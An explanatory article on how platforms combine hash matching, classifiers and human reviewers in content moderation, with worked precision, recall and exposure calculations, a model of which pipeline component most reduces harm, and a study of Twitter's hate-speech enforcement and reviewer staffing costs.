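# Where safety resides in content moderation systems that combine classifiers and human reviewers

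## How a moderation pipeline works

Content moderation is how online platforms decide what users may post and what happens to posts and accounts that break the rules. A few volunteers can read everything on a small forum, but nobody can do that on Facebook and Instagram, where users produce hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) by Meta, which owns both platforms. Platforms of that size use software to sort the material and people to judge part of it. The software includes classifiers, which are models that score how likely each item is to violate a rule. The people, called reviewers, decide whether an item or account does violate one. The moderation pipeline is the whole chain from upload to final outcome, including the written rules, user reports, penalties and appeals.

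Violating content here means content that breaks the platform's written rules, whether or not it does harm. A cruel post can stay within the rules, and a rule against nudity can cover a harmless medical photograph. A pipeline can fail by leaving up violating content (under-removal) or by taking down content that follows the rules (over-removal). Over-removal harms people who lose a post, or a whole account, without having done anything wrong.

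### One post, from upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes most of what happens after someone uploads a short video. YouTube and Meta use very similar processes.

The simplest check compares an upload with files that are already banned. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains that hash matching converts an image into a digital fingerprint (a "hash") and compares it with a database of fingerprints to catch new uploads of the same image or a similar version. TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain to block known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends the technique to certain services for intimate images shared without consent, and YouTube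 uses it to catch re-uploads of videos it has already found to violate its rules. Hash matching can't catch a new file whose fingerprint isn't on any list. *Understanding CSAM detection*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, notes that companies therefore add classifiers to find new material.

If nothing matches, the video goes to the classifiers. On TikTok, software checks the images, audio, titles, descriptions and keywords before the video appears. Classifiers typically give a score between 0 and 1, often a separate one for each rule. Our video might get 0.80 for graphic violence and 0.04 for hate speech.

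Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The pipeline acts when the model's score reaches a threshold, and there are usually at least two thresholds. With hypothetical numbers, a platform might automatically remove everything above 0.95, send everything between 0.60 and 0.95 to reviewers, and publish the rest. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described this arrangement without numbers. The system may remove a post automatically when its confidence is very high, and it ranks less certain cases in a queue for reviewers. TikTok limits automatic removal to the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity.

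In 2024, over 96% of the content that TikTok's automation removed had not been viewed by anyone before its removal. This figure does not include content the automation missed.

Our video, at 0.80, joins the review queue, the ordered list of items waiting for a reviewer. The order matters a lot on any platform where posts stay visible while they wait. Meta ranks items by severity (how much harm the content could lead to), virality (how fast people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it violates a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has their own queue, and posts that need context to judge go to teams with the right language and subject knowledge.

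Both classifiers and user reports send posts to the review queue, and TikTok's software may send videos with many views back to reviewers. YouTube acts on a user-flagged video only after a person has reviewed it, whereas Meta lets its software uphold or reject some reports without human review.

The reviewer then compares the video with the written rules and chooses an outcome. Besides removing a video, YouTube can restrict it to adults or turn off sharing and comments, and TikTok can leave it up but keep it out of the main recommendation feed. If a case is too hard or too serious for routine review, the reviewer can escalate it to specialists or senior staff. When TikTok finds a specific, credible and imminent threat to someone's life, it tells the police. Meta also trains its models on every decision its reviewers make, so a classifier partly reflects earlier reviewers' judgments, including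 their mistakes.

Platforms usually penalize an account when they remove its content. YouTube gives a warning for the first violation and a strike for the next. One strike stops the channel from posting for a week, a second stops it for two weeks, and YouTube terminates the channel after three within 90 days. TikTok's strikes also expire after 90 days, but the number that leads to a ban depends on the rule, with fewer needed for hateful ideology than for spam. Both companies can close an account over a single severe violation.

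The platform then tells the user about the decision and gives a reason. TikTok does this in the app and YouTube does it by email. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to send affected users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The DSA also requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Finally, the user can appeal. At both TikTok and YouTube, a person reviews the appeal and either upholds or reverses the decision.

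### Who owns which step

Engineers are responsible for the matching and the scoring. At Meta, artificial intelligence teams build general models that recognise what is in a photo or interpret text, and "integrity" teams turn those into narrower models that predict whether content violates policy.

Policy staff are responsible for the rules, and they also influence what the software detects. At TikTok, specialists in topics such as hate speech work with experts on local markets to maintain the software's detection rules, adding keywords as new kinds of abuse appear.

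Reviewers are responsible for individual decisions. Many work for outside contractors rather than for the platform. TikTok's terms of service, for example, allow service providers and business partners to use human moderation to identify suspected violations. Escalated cases go to the company's own experts, who at Meta work in the Global Operations and Content Policy teams.

Engineers tune the thresholds, but a threshold also sets how many wrongful removals a company will accept in order to catch one more violation, which is a business and political choice. Executives sometimes make that choice in public. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", and that for less severe violations it would wait for somebody to report the post (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s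 Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change doesn't require a better or worse classifier, because the same scores can lead to different actions.

This division of labour limits what each group can fix. Reviewers cannot correct a miss if the post never enters their queue, and a better model won't help when the rules allow a harmful post.

### Counting the mistakes

Take 10,000 posts, of which 30 violate the rules. The system removes 40 posts, and 20 of those were violating.

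| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Left up | 10 | 9,950 | 9,960 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Suppose a system takes down 40 posts, 20 of which violate the rules, and leaves up 10 other violating posts. Precision is the share of items acted on that were violating, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. Recall is the share of all violating items that the system acted on, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. The 10 violating posts still up are under-removal, and the 20 innocent posts taken down are over-removal. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the system then acts only on the posts it scores highest.

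Plain accuracy is close to useless here. This system handles 9,970 of the 10,000 posts correctly (99.7%), but so would a system that removed nothing.

The reason is rarity. Of the 9,970 innocent posts, the system wrongly removes 20, a false alarm rate of 0.2%. That sounds excellent, and still half of the removals are wrong, because innocent posts outnumber violating ones by more than 300 to 1. Suppose instead that 3,000 of the 10,000 posts were violating, and leave the system's two rates as they are. It would now catch 2,000 violations and wrongly remove about 14 posts, for a precision above 99%. The classifier is no better than before; only the mix of posts has changed. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that violate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate,

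$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When the share of posts that violate the rules, *p*, is small, wrong flags outnumber right ones once the false alarm rate, *f*, exceeds roughly *r* times *p*, where *r* is the share of violating posts the system catches. In the example, that point is two thirds of 0.3%, or 0.2%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system would flag about 100 innocent posts and at most 30 violating ones.

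Violations on real platforms are about this rare. In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). (These are shares of views, not posts, but they give the order of magnitude.) The same report puts precision across all enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, far better than in the toy example. That average is a poor guide to how well the pipeline handles threats. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so overall precision mostly reflects the rules with the most removals.

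The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. This is compatible with roughly one removal in ten being a mistake, because Meta removes only a small share of all content. Even a rate this low can mean many mistakes, since 0.1% of a hundred billion posts is a hundred million.

Someone also has to determine which posts actually broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* describes how people re-examine a sample of the items the company acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Meta therefore measures its reviewers and classifiers against another human judgment under the same rules. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are among all the posts left up. In the example, a random sample of a thousand of those posts would contain about one missed violation.

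Precision and recall both count posts, and a post that nobody sees does little damage. Exposure is how often users see violating content before it comes down, if it ever does. Platforms usually express it as a share of all views, under names such as "prevalence" or, at YouTube, "Violative View Rate". Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula that Pinterest uses:

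$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here *C* is the number of views that item *j* received in a day, and *Y* is 1 if the item violates the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the 10,000 posts collect a million views between them, and nobody sees the 20 violating posts before the system removes them. Recall is 67% however many views the ten missed posts get, but exposure is 0.01% if they get ten views each and about 2% if one of them gets 20,000.

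Facebook (2019) listed four ways people come to see violating content. The platform finds it too late, finds it but takes time to review it, reviews it and wrongly leaves it up, or never learns of it. Each involves a different part of the pipeline. The company noted that content nobody detected or reported sometimes accounts for more of the exposure than delays do, though public attention tends to go to the delays.

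Rarity makes this measurement difficult too, because a plain random sample of views contains very few violations. Pinterest therefore samples widely viewed and high-scoring items more often, then weights each one down in proportion to its extra chance of selection so that the estimate still represents all views. With the same number of labels, the share of violating items in Dobi and colleagues' samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when they sampled by views alone, depending on the rule.

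### The same structure around AI chatbots

Companies that run AI chatbots use much the same pipeline for conversations instead of posts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes ChatGPT's. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag conversations and accounts. Trained staff review the flagged material in context, then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal.

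Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its model, Claude, and run during the conversation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the possible responses: giving the model extra instructions that steer its answer, stopping the answer, warning the user, or closing the account. According to an older Anthropic policy document, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, people review edge cases and audit the automated systems, and thresholds trigger both automatic actions and reviews.

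Moderating a chatbot differs in some ways from moderating a social network. Developers train the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so the system that produces the content has its own safeguard. Private conversations have no audience, which removes most of the user reports that a social network relies on and makes view counts nearly meaningless. Content often has to be judged across several messages, because, as OpenAI points out, a message can seem harmless alone and worrying as part of a long pattern. Rarity causes the same problem on both. If people who plan violence are rarer among a chatbot's users than nudity is in a Facebook feed, the false alarm rate has to be even lower for the reviewers' queue to hold more real cases than false ones.

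## What it means for safety to reside in a component

### A claim about outcomes

A safety property is a claim about what happens to people, such as "in any given week, few users see a credible death threat" or "few people lose an account without having broken a rule". "The classifier has 95% recall on threats" is only a claim about one part of the pipeline. It can be true while thousands of people see threats, for instance because the flagged posts sat in a queue all weekend.

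The exact wording of a safety property matters because exposure can be measured in different ways. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures for illegal posts. Prevalence is the average share of illegal content in users' feeds, impressions are the number of times users see it, and reach is the number of different people who see any. If one person sees the same threat fifty times, that counts as fifty impressions and a reach of one. "Few users see a death threat" is a claim about reach, but most exposure figures that platforms publish are shares of views.

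A component can do its own job well and still leave people worse off. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark scores as component properties that responsible design needs but that don't establish safety. (AUC is a common summary score for classifiers.) One of its examples is a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States. The model's developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have fixed that. Similarly, a moderation classifier predicts rule-breaking rather than harm.

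### Removal, sensitivity and attribution

Safety resides in a component when a safety property depends on that component more than on the others. But "depends" is ambiguous, and there are at least three ways to check whether a property depends on a component.

The removal test is to remove a component and see how much worse the outcome gets. The sensitivity test is to improve the component, change nothing else, and see how much harm decreases. Incident attribution means starting from a particular failure and looking for the single change that would have prevented it.

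Nuclear engineers have had numerical versions of the removal and sensitivity tests for decades. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined a safety feature's "risk achievement worth" as its importance in keeping risk at the present level, and its "risk reduction worth" as its importance in lowering risk further. Plants can use achievement worth to decide what to maintain most carefully and reduction worth to decide what to improve next. A part can have high achievement worth but low reduction worth, for instance, if risk would rise sharply without it but it already works about as well as it ever will.

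### A model with four factors

A small model shows how far apart the tests can be. Suppose that a platform removes posts only after a person has reviewed them. The share of harmful exposure that the pipeline prevents is then

$$P = c \times q \times d \times t$$

Here *c* is rule coverage, the share of harmful exposure that comes from content the written rules forbid. *q* is the share of violating content that reaches review, and *d* is the reviewer detection rate, the share of that content reviewers recognise as violating. *t* is the share of a post's exposure still to come when the platform acts.

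Suppose the four values are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and that a set of threats would collect 100,000 views without moderation. Threats that break the rules account for 80,000 of those views. Half of that content reaches a reviewer, which leaves 40,000 views, and reviewers recognise nine tenths of it, which leaves 36,000. People have already seen these posts 14,400 times when the platform removes them, so removal prevents the other 21,600 views. This is only 21.6% of the original total, even though every factor is at least one half.

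Now raise each factor to 1 in turn and leave the other three where they are.

| Factor | Present value | Share prevented if raised to 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 0.8 | 27% | 5.4 |
| Share reaching review | 0.5 | 43.2% | 21.6 |
| Reviewer detection rate | 0.9 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Exposure still to come | 0.6 | 36% | 14.4 |

Getting every violating post to a reviewer would double the share prevented, while perfect reviewers would hardly change it. Raising a factor to 1 divides *P* by that factor's present value, so raising the smallest factor to 1 increases *P* the most. By contrast, a 10% relative improvement has the same effect whichever of the four factors it applies to, raising *P* to 23.8%.

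A component can rarely be made perfect, so it is more practical to compare improvements the platform can afford. Raising the share that reaches review from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 4.3 points. Acting faster, so that the share of exposure still to come rises from 0.6 to 0.7, adds 3.6 points. If acting faster costs half as much, speed is the bottleneck, meaning the part whose improvement would currently reduce harm most for a given cost, even though it ranks below routing in the table.

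The removal test ranks reviewers first, although they came last under the sensitivity test. Suppose that classifiers find 37.5% of violating posts and that user reports, independently, find 20%. Together they miss 0.625 × 0.8, or half, which is the source of the earlier 0.5. Without user reports, *P* falls from 21.6% to 16.2%. Without classifiers it falls to 8.6%, and without reviewers it falls to zero, because nobody is left to make the decision.

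The effect of removing a component depends heavily on what replaces it, though. If the platform dismissed its reviewers and deleted everything that classifiers or users flagged, *P* would *rise* to at least 24%, but the platform would also delete every innocent post in the queue.

Attribution concerns what would have prevented the harm in a particular incident. For example, a user posts a threat on Friday night. The rules forbid it and the classifier flags it, but its target reads it on Saturday, before a reviewer recognises it and takes it down on Monday. A shorter wait for review would have prevented the harm. For this platform, then, the removal test points to the reviewers, the sensitivity test to the routing of posts into review, and this incident to the speed of the queue.

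The disagreement remains even when many incidents are counted. Sorted by where things first went wrong, the 78,400 views that the pipeline fails to prevent include 20,000 of posts the rules allow, 40,000 of posts that never reach review, 4,000 due to reviewers' mistakes and 14,400 that happen before removal. The rules account for more views than delay does, but perfect rules would prevent only 5,400, because most of the newly forbidden posts would then miss review or come down late. Instant removal would prevent all 14,400. Counting views by the first failure therefore exaggerates the value of fixing the early steps.

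Attribution also depends on where the investigator stops. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, describes an American Airlines DC-10 whose cargo door opened in flight in 1972. Part of the cabin floor gave way, and the crew lost the control cables that ran through it but managed to land. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix meant to stop handlers from forcing it. Two years later, the same sequence on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 killed 346 people near Paris. A platform makes the same kind of choice when it traces a missed threat to the reviewer who dismissed it and doesn't examine what the reviewer was able to see or who wrote the rule.

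### What the model leaves out

The factors aren't independent in practice, although multiplying them assumes they are. Platforms push widely shared posts up the queue, so the half of violating posts that reaches review might account for 80% of the views. In that case the right value for *q* is 0.8, and *P* is 34.6%. Classifiers also tend to find blatant cases, which are easy for reviewers too. A detection rate of 0.9 on today's queue may therefore be too optimistic for posts that don't yet reach it.

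Improving one factor can also worsen another. Suppose the platform doubles *q* to 1 by sending twice as many violating posts to the same reviewers, along with the accompanying false alarms. If the longer queue halves *t* to 0.3, then *P* is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.3, which is still 21.6%, even though doubling *q* looked like the best improvement in the table.

The model counts every view as equally harmful, which is wrong for a death threat, where one view by the target may matter more than a thousand by strangers. It also leaves out wrongful removals, so a platform that deleted every upload on arrival would score 100%. Decisions need a second calculation for the people who lose posts or accounts, and no formula can determine how to weigh their losses against the harm from views. Automatic removal also needs a separate calculation because it bypasses the reviewer.

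*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the US nuclear regulator, describes a similar problem in reactor safety. The committee warned that an incomplete risk model, such as one that neglects fires or human performance, distorts the importance of every part in it. It added that parts which look insignificant individually may be significant as a group. The four factors behave similarly. Perfect routing adds 21.6 points and instant removal adds 14.4, but the two together add 50.4, because each makes the other more valuable.

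Some researchers have tried to measure *t*, or something close to it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) covers Facebook posts by 2,551 US news sources before and during the Capitol riot of January 2021, including 10,811 posts that later disappeared. The researchers used posts that stayed up on the same page to predict how much engagement each removed post would have attracted. Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, and removal prevented only 21% of the predicted engagement. The true figure is probably lower, because the method could miss up to a day of engagement before each deletion.

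If 0.21 replaces 0.6 in the model, *P* drops to 7.6%, and the bottleneck may change too. Sending everything to review would then raise *P* to 15.1%, while instant removal would raise it to 36%. Because 0.21 describes engagement with news posts rather than views of death threats, it shouldn't be used as an estimate for threats, but it does show that one measured value can reverse the ranking.

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, says moderation on Facebook "doesn't have much impact on user experience because it happens too late" (Northeastern University, 2025). In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) propose that platforms measure "prevented dissemination", which relies on predicting how a post would have gone on to spread. Although that prediction is a guess about something that never happened, the measure is much closer to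 a safety property than the number of posts removed.

Delays can be far longer than a weekend. Truong and colleagues examined platforms' own records of illegal content removed in the EU in 2024 and found typical delays from several days to weeks, depending on the platform. In their simulation, removal has a negligible effect once the delay exceeds a couple of weeks. A rough calculation gives a feel for the scale. Suppose that a post's views die away exponentially, with a mean age of θ hours, and that removal times follow an exponential curve with a mean of τ hours, as Truong and colleagues found they roughly do. Then

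$$t = \frac{\theta}{\theta + \tau}$$

If 90% of views come within 30 hours, θ is about 13 hours. Then *t* is about 0.6 for an average delay of nine hours, 0.35 for a day, and 0.07 for a week. Resharing would change these figures, because early removal also stops later copies from spreading.

### The case that only whole systems are safe

Leveson would object to the whole idea of looking for safety in a part. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

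1. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, adds that the system's stakeholders decide which losses count.
2. Parts can all work as specified and still cause a loss together. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected them to. The software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The lander crashed although no part had failed.
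3. Parts can depart from their specifications without causing a loss. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation.
4. Whether a part's behaviour causes a loss depends on its surroundings. A reliable gun is safe to fire in an empty desert and dangerous in a crowded mall.
5. Therefore nobody can tell whether a part is safe by examining it alone. To call a valve "safe" means nothing without knowing about the plant around it.

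*Engineering a Safer World* concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property". For example, suppose a classifier correctly flags a threat posted in a group of three people, one of whom is the target. The queue correctly ranks posts by how many people are likely to see them, so this one stays near the bottom. Every part has met its specification, but the threat is still waiting for review.

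Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about AI models in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse, which a model may lack the information to recognise. A phishing email may just tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. Since the model can't tell criminals from honest marketers, it has to write such emails for both or refuse both, and better training can't supply the missing information. Defences against misuse must therefore sit mostly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people who look back over an account's hundreds of queries to judge its purpose better than a model that has to decide on each query as it arrives.

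They allow exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They also think model-level work has some use. They suspect that people keep believing in safe models because the belief is convenient. If it were true, companies could certify a model before release, and everyone would know whom to hold liable if a certified model proved unsafe.

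One objection to the view that safety belongs to the whole system is that it doesn't identify what to fix. A manager who can afford either ten engineers or fifty reviewers can't use it to choose between them. It can also give each team an excuse not to take responsibility.

The argument shows only that nobody can assess a part in isolation. It doesn't rule out the sensitivity test, because the part stays in the working pipeline while somebody changes it and measures the outcome. A platform could, for example, send a random half of its reported threats to a faster queue and compare how many people saw the threats in each half. Similarly, it makes sense to ask how much safer a plant would be with a better valve, even if it is meaningless to ask whether the valve itself is safe.

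Leveson accepts much of this, and writes that engineers still need to understand individual components and control both their behaviour and their interactions. *Engineering a Safer World* declines to rank causes by importance, but it endorses a rule from Haddon, an earlier safety researcher, that effort should go where it will most reduce future losses, with preference for factors that are easy to change and that prevent large classes of accident. This is close to the definition of a bottleneck. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues similarly that in AI the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help anyone choose.

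The systems view still limits how far a result generalizes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the processes around an advanced AI model, including input filters, output monitoring, content moderation and incident response, and warns that their interactions may produce behaviour that analysing each one alone would miss. The overloaded queue is an example. So "safety resides in the routing" can only mean that better routing would reduce harm most in this pipeline, with its present rules, staff and users. That could change if the platform hires more reviewers or rewrites the rules, so someone would have to measure again.

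### Layers and chains

Many people in safety work instead think of the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes a hazardous system as having several layers of defence, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many layers momentarily line up.

This is almost the reverse of the four-factor model. If three independent layers each stop half of all threats, a threat gets through only when all three miss it, so together they stop 87.5%. If they were instead steps that each succeeded half the time and all had to succeed, the pipeline would stop only 12.5%. Real pipelines contain both arrangements. Classifiers and user reports are layers, because either can bring a post to review. Review and removal form a chain, because a harmful post comes down only if the reviewer decides correctly and the platform carries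 out the decision.

The tests give different results for layers and chains. Removing one layer may do little damage if the others compensate, so each layer can look dispensable until someone removes two. Attribution is ambiguous for layers because repairing any one of them would have prevented the accident. In a chain where two steps failed, attribution is difficult for the opposite reason, since no single change would have prevented the harm.

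How much protection the layers give depends on why they have holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for this assumption. They also criticise the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities together and ignoring the tiny result. The first criticism fits the popular diagram better than it fits Reason, who wrote that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns. He distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure. Managers and designers create these latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years.

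A latent condition can weaken several layers at once. Suppose a platform launches in a new country before it has hired anyone who speaks the language. Its classifiers have few examples to learn from, its reviewers can't read the posts, and the form for reporting a threat is in English. Two layers that each miss one threat in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes are independent. That is doubtful here, and also when both layers use similar language models.

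Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety. An added layer can also cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They prefer to eliminate the hazard. On a social network that might mean stopping strangers from sending private messages to people who don't follow them, so that fewer threats arrive. The four-factor model would leave out this benefit, because it counts only the exposure that moderation prevents after somebody has posted.

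## What classifiers can rank and what they can decide

A platform can use a classifier's scores to decide whether items break a rule and act on the answer, or to rank items in the order people should review them. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but a system that removes everything scoring above 0.95 would stop removing anything.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how the score is used. If software removes posts by itself, a user loses a harmless post that scores high, but the same mistake takes only perhaps half a minute of a reviewer's time when the score just sets the order of a review queue. A ranking can therefore be useful even if most of the items at the top are harmless, as long as violating items are much more common there than elsewhere.

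A ranking becomes a decision when reviewers run out of time, because the lower-ranked posts they haven't read stay up. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026), which proposes a review queue for misinformation, warns that a low growth forecast should lower a post's priority only relative to other posts and "should not certify safety".

### One day of Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on data from Twitter, now X. They started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought the company. They collected each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted.

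They drew 540,000 original tweets from this, covering eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. For each language and each country, they took 30,000 at random and another 15,000 with odds proportional to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes).

Three native speakers labelled every tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. They labelled a tweet hateful if it promoted violence against a protected group, such as one defined by race, religion or gender, or directly attacked one. They labelled it offensive if it was abusive or profane but did not target a protected group. The policy allowed offensive tweets. For about half the sample, the annotators also marked scams and adult content.

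On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. That is about 225,000 a day, of which about 11,000 were explicitly violent. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day in the order they were posted would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still up. They counted a tweet as removed if Twitter had suspended the account or if the tweet was gone. Twitter's data don't show who deleted a tweet, so the count includes tweets that users chose to delete.

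### What Twitter removed

Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were no longer available. Twitter removed at most that share after the tweets were collected, since users deleted some of them themselves. Suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, account for 8.6% of the 706 tweets. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the users who hadn't.

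Tonneau and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of content raised the chance of removal, compared with neutral tweets in the same language by similar authors. Scams raised it by 29 percentage points and adult content by 17. Hate raised it by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Other versions of the calculation gave figures for hate as high as 2.8 points in the language samples. In the country samples it was 5.5 points, mostly because of India.

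The researchers found no sign that Twitter gave priority to the worst cases either. Of the violent hateful tweets, 20.0% had disappeared, compared with 20.4% of other hateful tweets. But with only 60 violent tweets, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared no more often than tweets that only one had.

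The result for adult content is less general than the headline figure suggests, because Turkish and Arabic tweets make up 504 of the 635 adult tweets that disappeared. In the other six languages, 24% of adult tweets disappeared, compared with 19% of hateful ones. In the four country samples, adult content had no measurable effect on removal. The scam result is more robust, with an effect of 26 points in those samples.

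### Poor judges, useful sorters

To see whether better use of software would have helped, the researchers tested the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers for each language, along with Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores toxicity. They also gave each tweet to GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI, with a definition of hate speech and no other context.

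None of the classifiers could be used to decide what was hate, because no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, which gave a yes or no instead of a score, caught much of the hate but with very low precision.

About half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, the top 3.2% would be 3,200 tweets, about 145 of them hateful. Deleting all 3,200 would remove about 21 other tweets for every hateful one. But reviewers who read them would find roughly 16 times as many hateful tweets as they would in 3,200 picked at random, which would contain only about nine.

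Most of the false alarms have recognisable causes. Offensive language with no protected target made up 38% of the top 0.5% of scores. It uses the same swear words as hate speech, and it is far more common. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, an earlier paper on tweets from the same day, give examples of other kinds:

- A tweet can quote hate in order to question it, as in "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?"
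- Some harmless statements are a few letters away from hateful ones. "Emigration is a catastrophy" would be an attack on immigrants with a slightly different first word.
- A reply such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves" may or may not be hateful, depending on the tweet it answers.

The hate that classifiers missed was more often ambiguous, and more often about politics or gender than hate speech in general. (*HateDay* used a broader definition than Twitter's policy and counted attacks on political groups.)

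Showing a classifier the whole conversation doesn't consistently improve it, even though a message's meaning can depend on what came before. *CST* (2026), a paper on sorting web discussions by risk, makes both points, giving the example of "I agree", which can support excluding someone or oppose it depending on the message above. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) similarly found that giving models the post that accompanied a meme had mixed effects and often made classification worse.

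Benchmarks hide much of this weakness. *HateDay* scored classifiers by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect ranking scores 100%. The classifiers' mean score was 87% on test sentences written by experts, 40% on academic datasets, and 9% on a random sample of real tweets. Part of the drop occurs because precision tends to fall when hate is rarer, and hate is much rarer on Twitter than in most test sets. But a platform has to work at the real rate, so the 9% figure is the relevant one.

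### The price of enough reviewers

If classifiers can sort but not judge, the amount of hate a platform catches depends on how far down the list its reviewers get. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this. The number of tweets that reviewers can cover in a day is

$$N = \frac{M \times r \times h}{k}$$

Here *M* is the number of reviewers, *r* the number of tweets each one reads per hour, *h* the hours in a shift, and *k* the number of people who judge each tweet. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three people per tweet, so each extra reviewer lets the team judge about 267 more tweets a day. They ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of early engagement (plus one). The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest.

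The staffing estimate uses the number of moderators X reported for each language under the DSA in 2023. It assumes that 31% of this workforce dealt with hate, because hate accounted for 31% of X's manual decisions in 2024. On these assumptions, the reported staff would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across the six languages with figures.

They then calculated the wage cost of preventing 80%, starting from $20 an hour in the United States and adjusting for local prices elsewhere. The percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

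| Tweets covered | Yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue (about $66 million) | 10% of global revenue (UK Online Safety Act) |
| German | About $21 million | €50 million, then about $52.5 million (Germany's NetzDG) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue (about $400 million) | 10% (UK) or 6% (DSA) |

The costs for English and German cover every tweet in those languages worldwide, which is more than either country's law requires. The total for all eight languages is above the EU's maximum. It is below the British maximum, but the difference is not statistically significant.

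That total would pay for about 21,700 reviewer positions. If one person judges each tweet and reads 200 an hour, the work would instead take 3,600 positions and 1.3% of revenue, but these figures leave out the costs of managers, training and offices.

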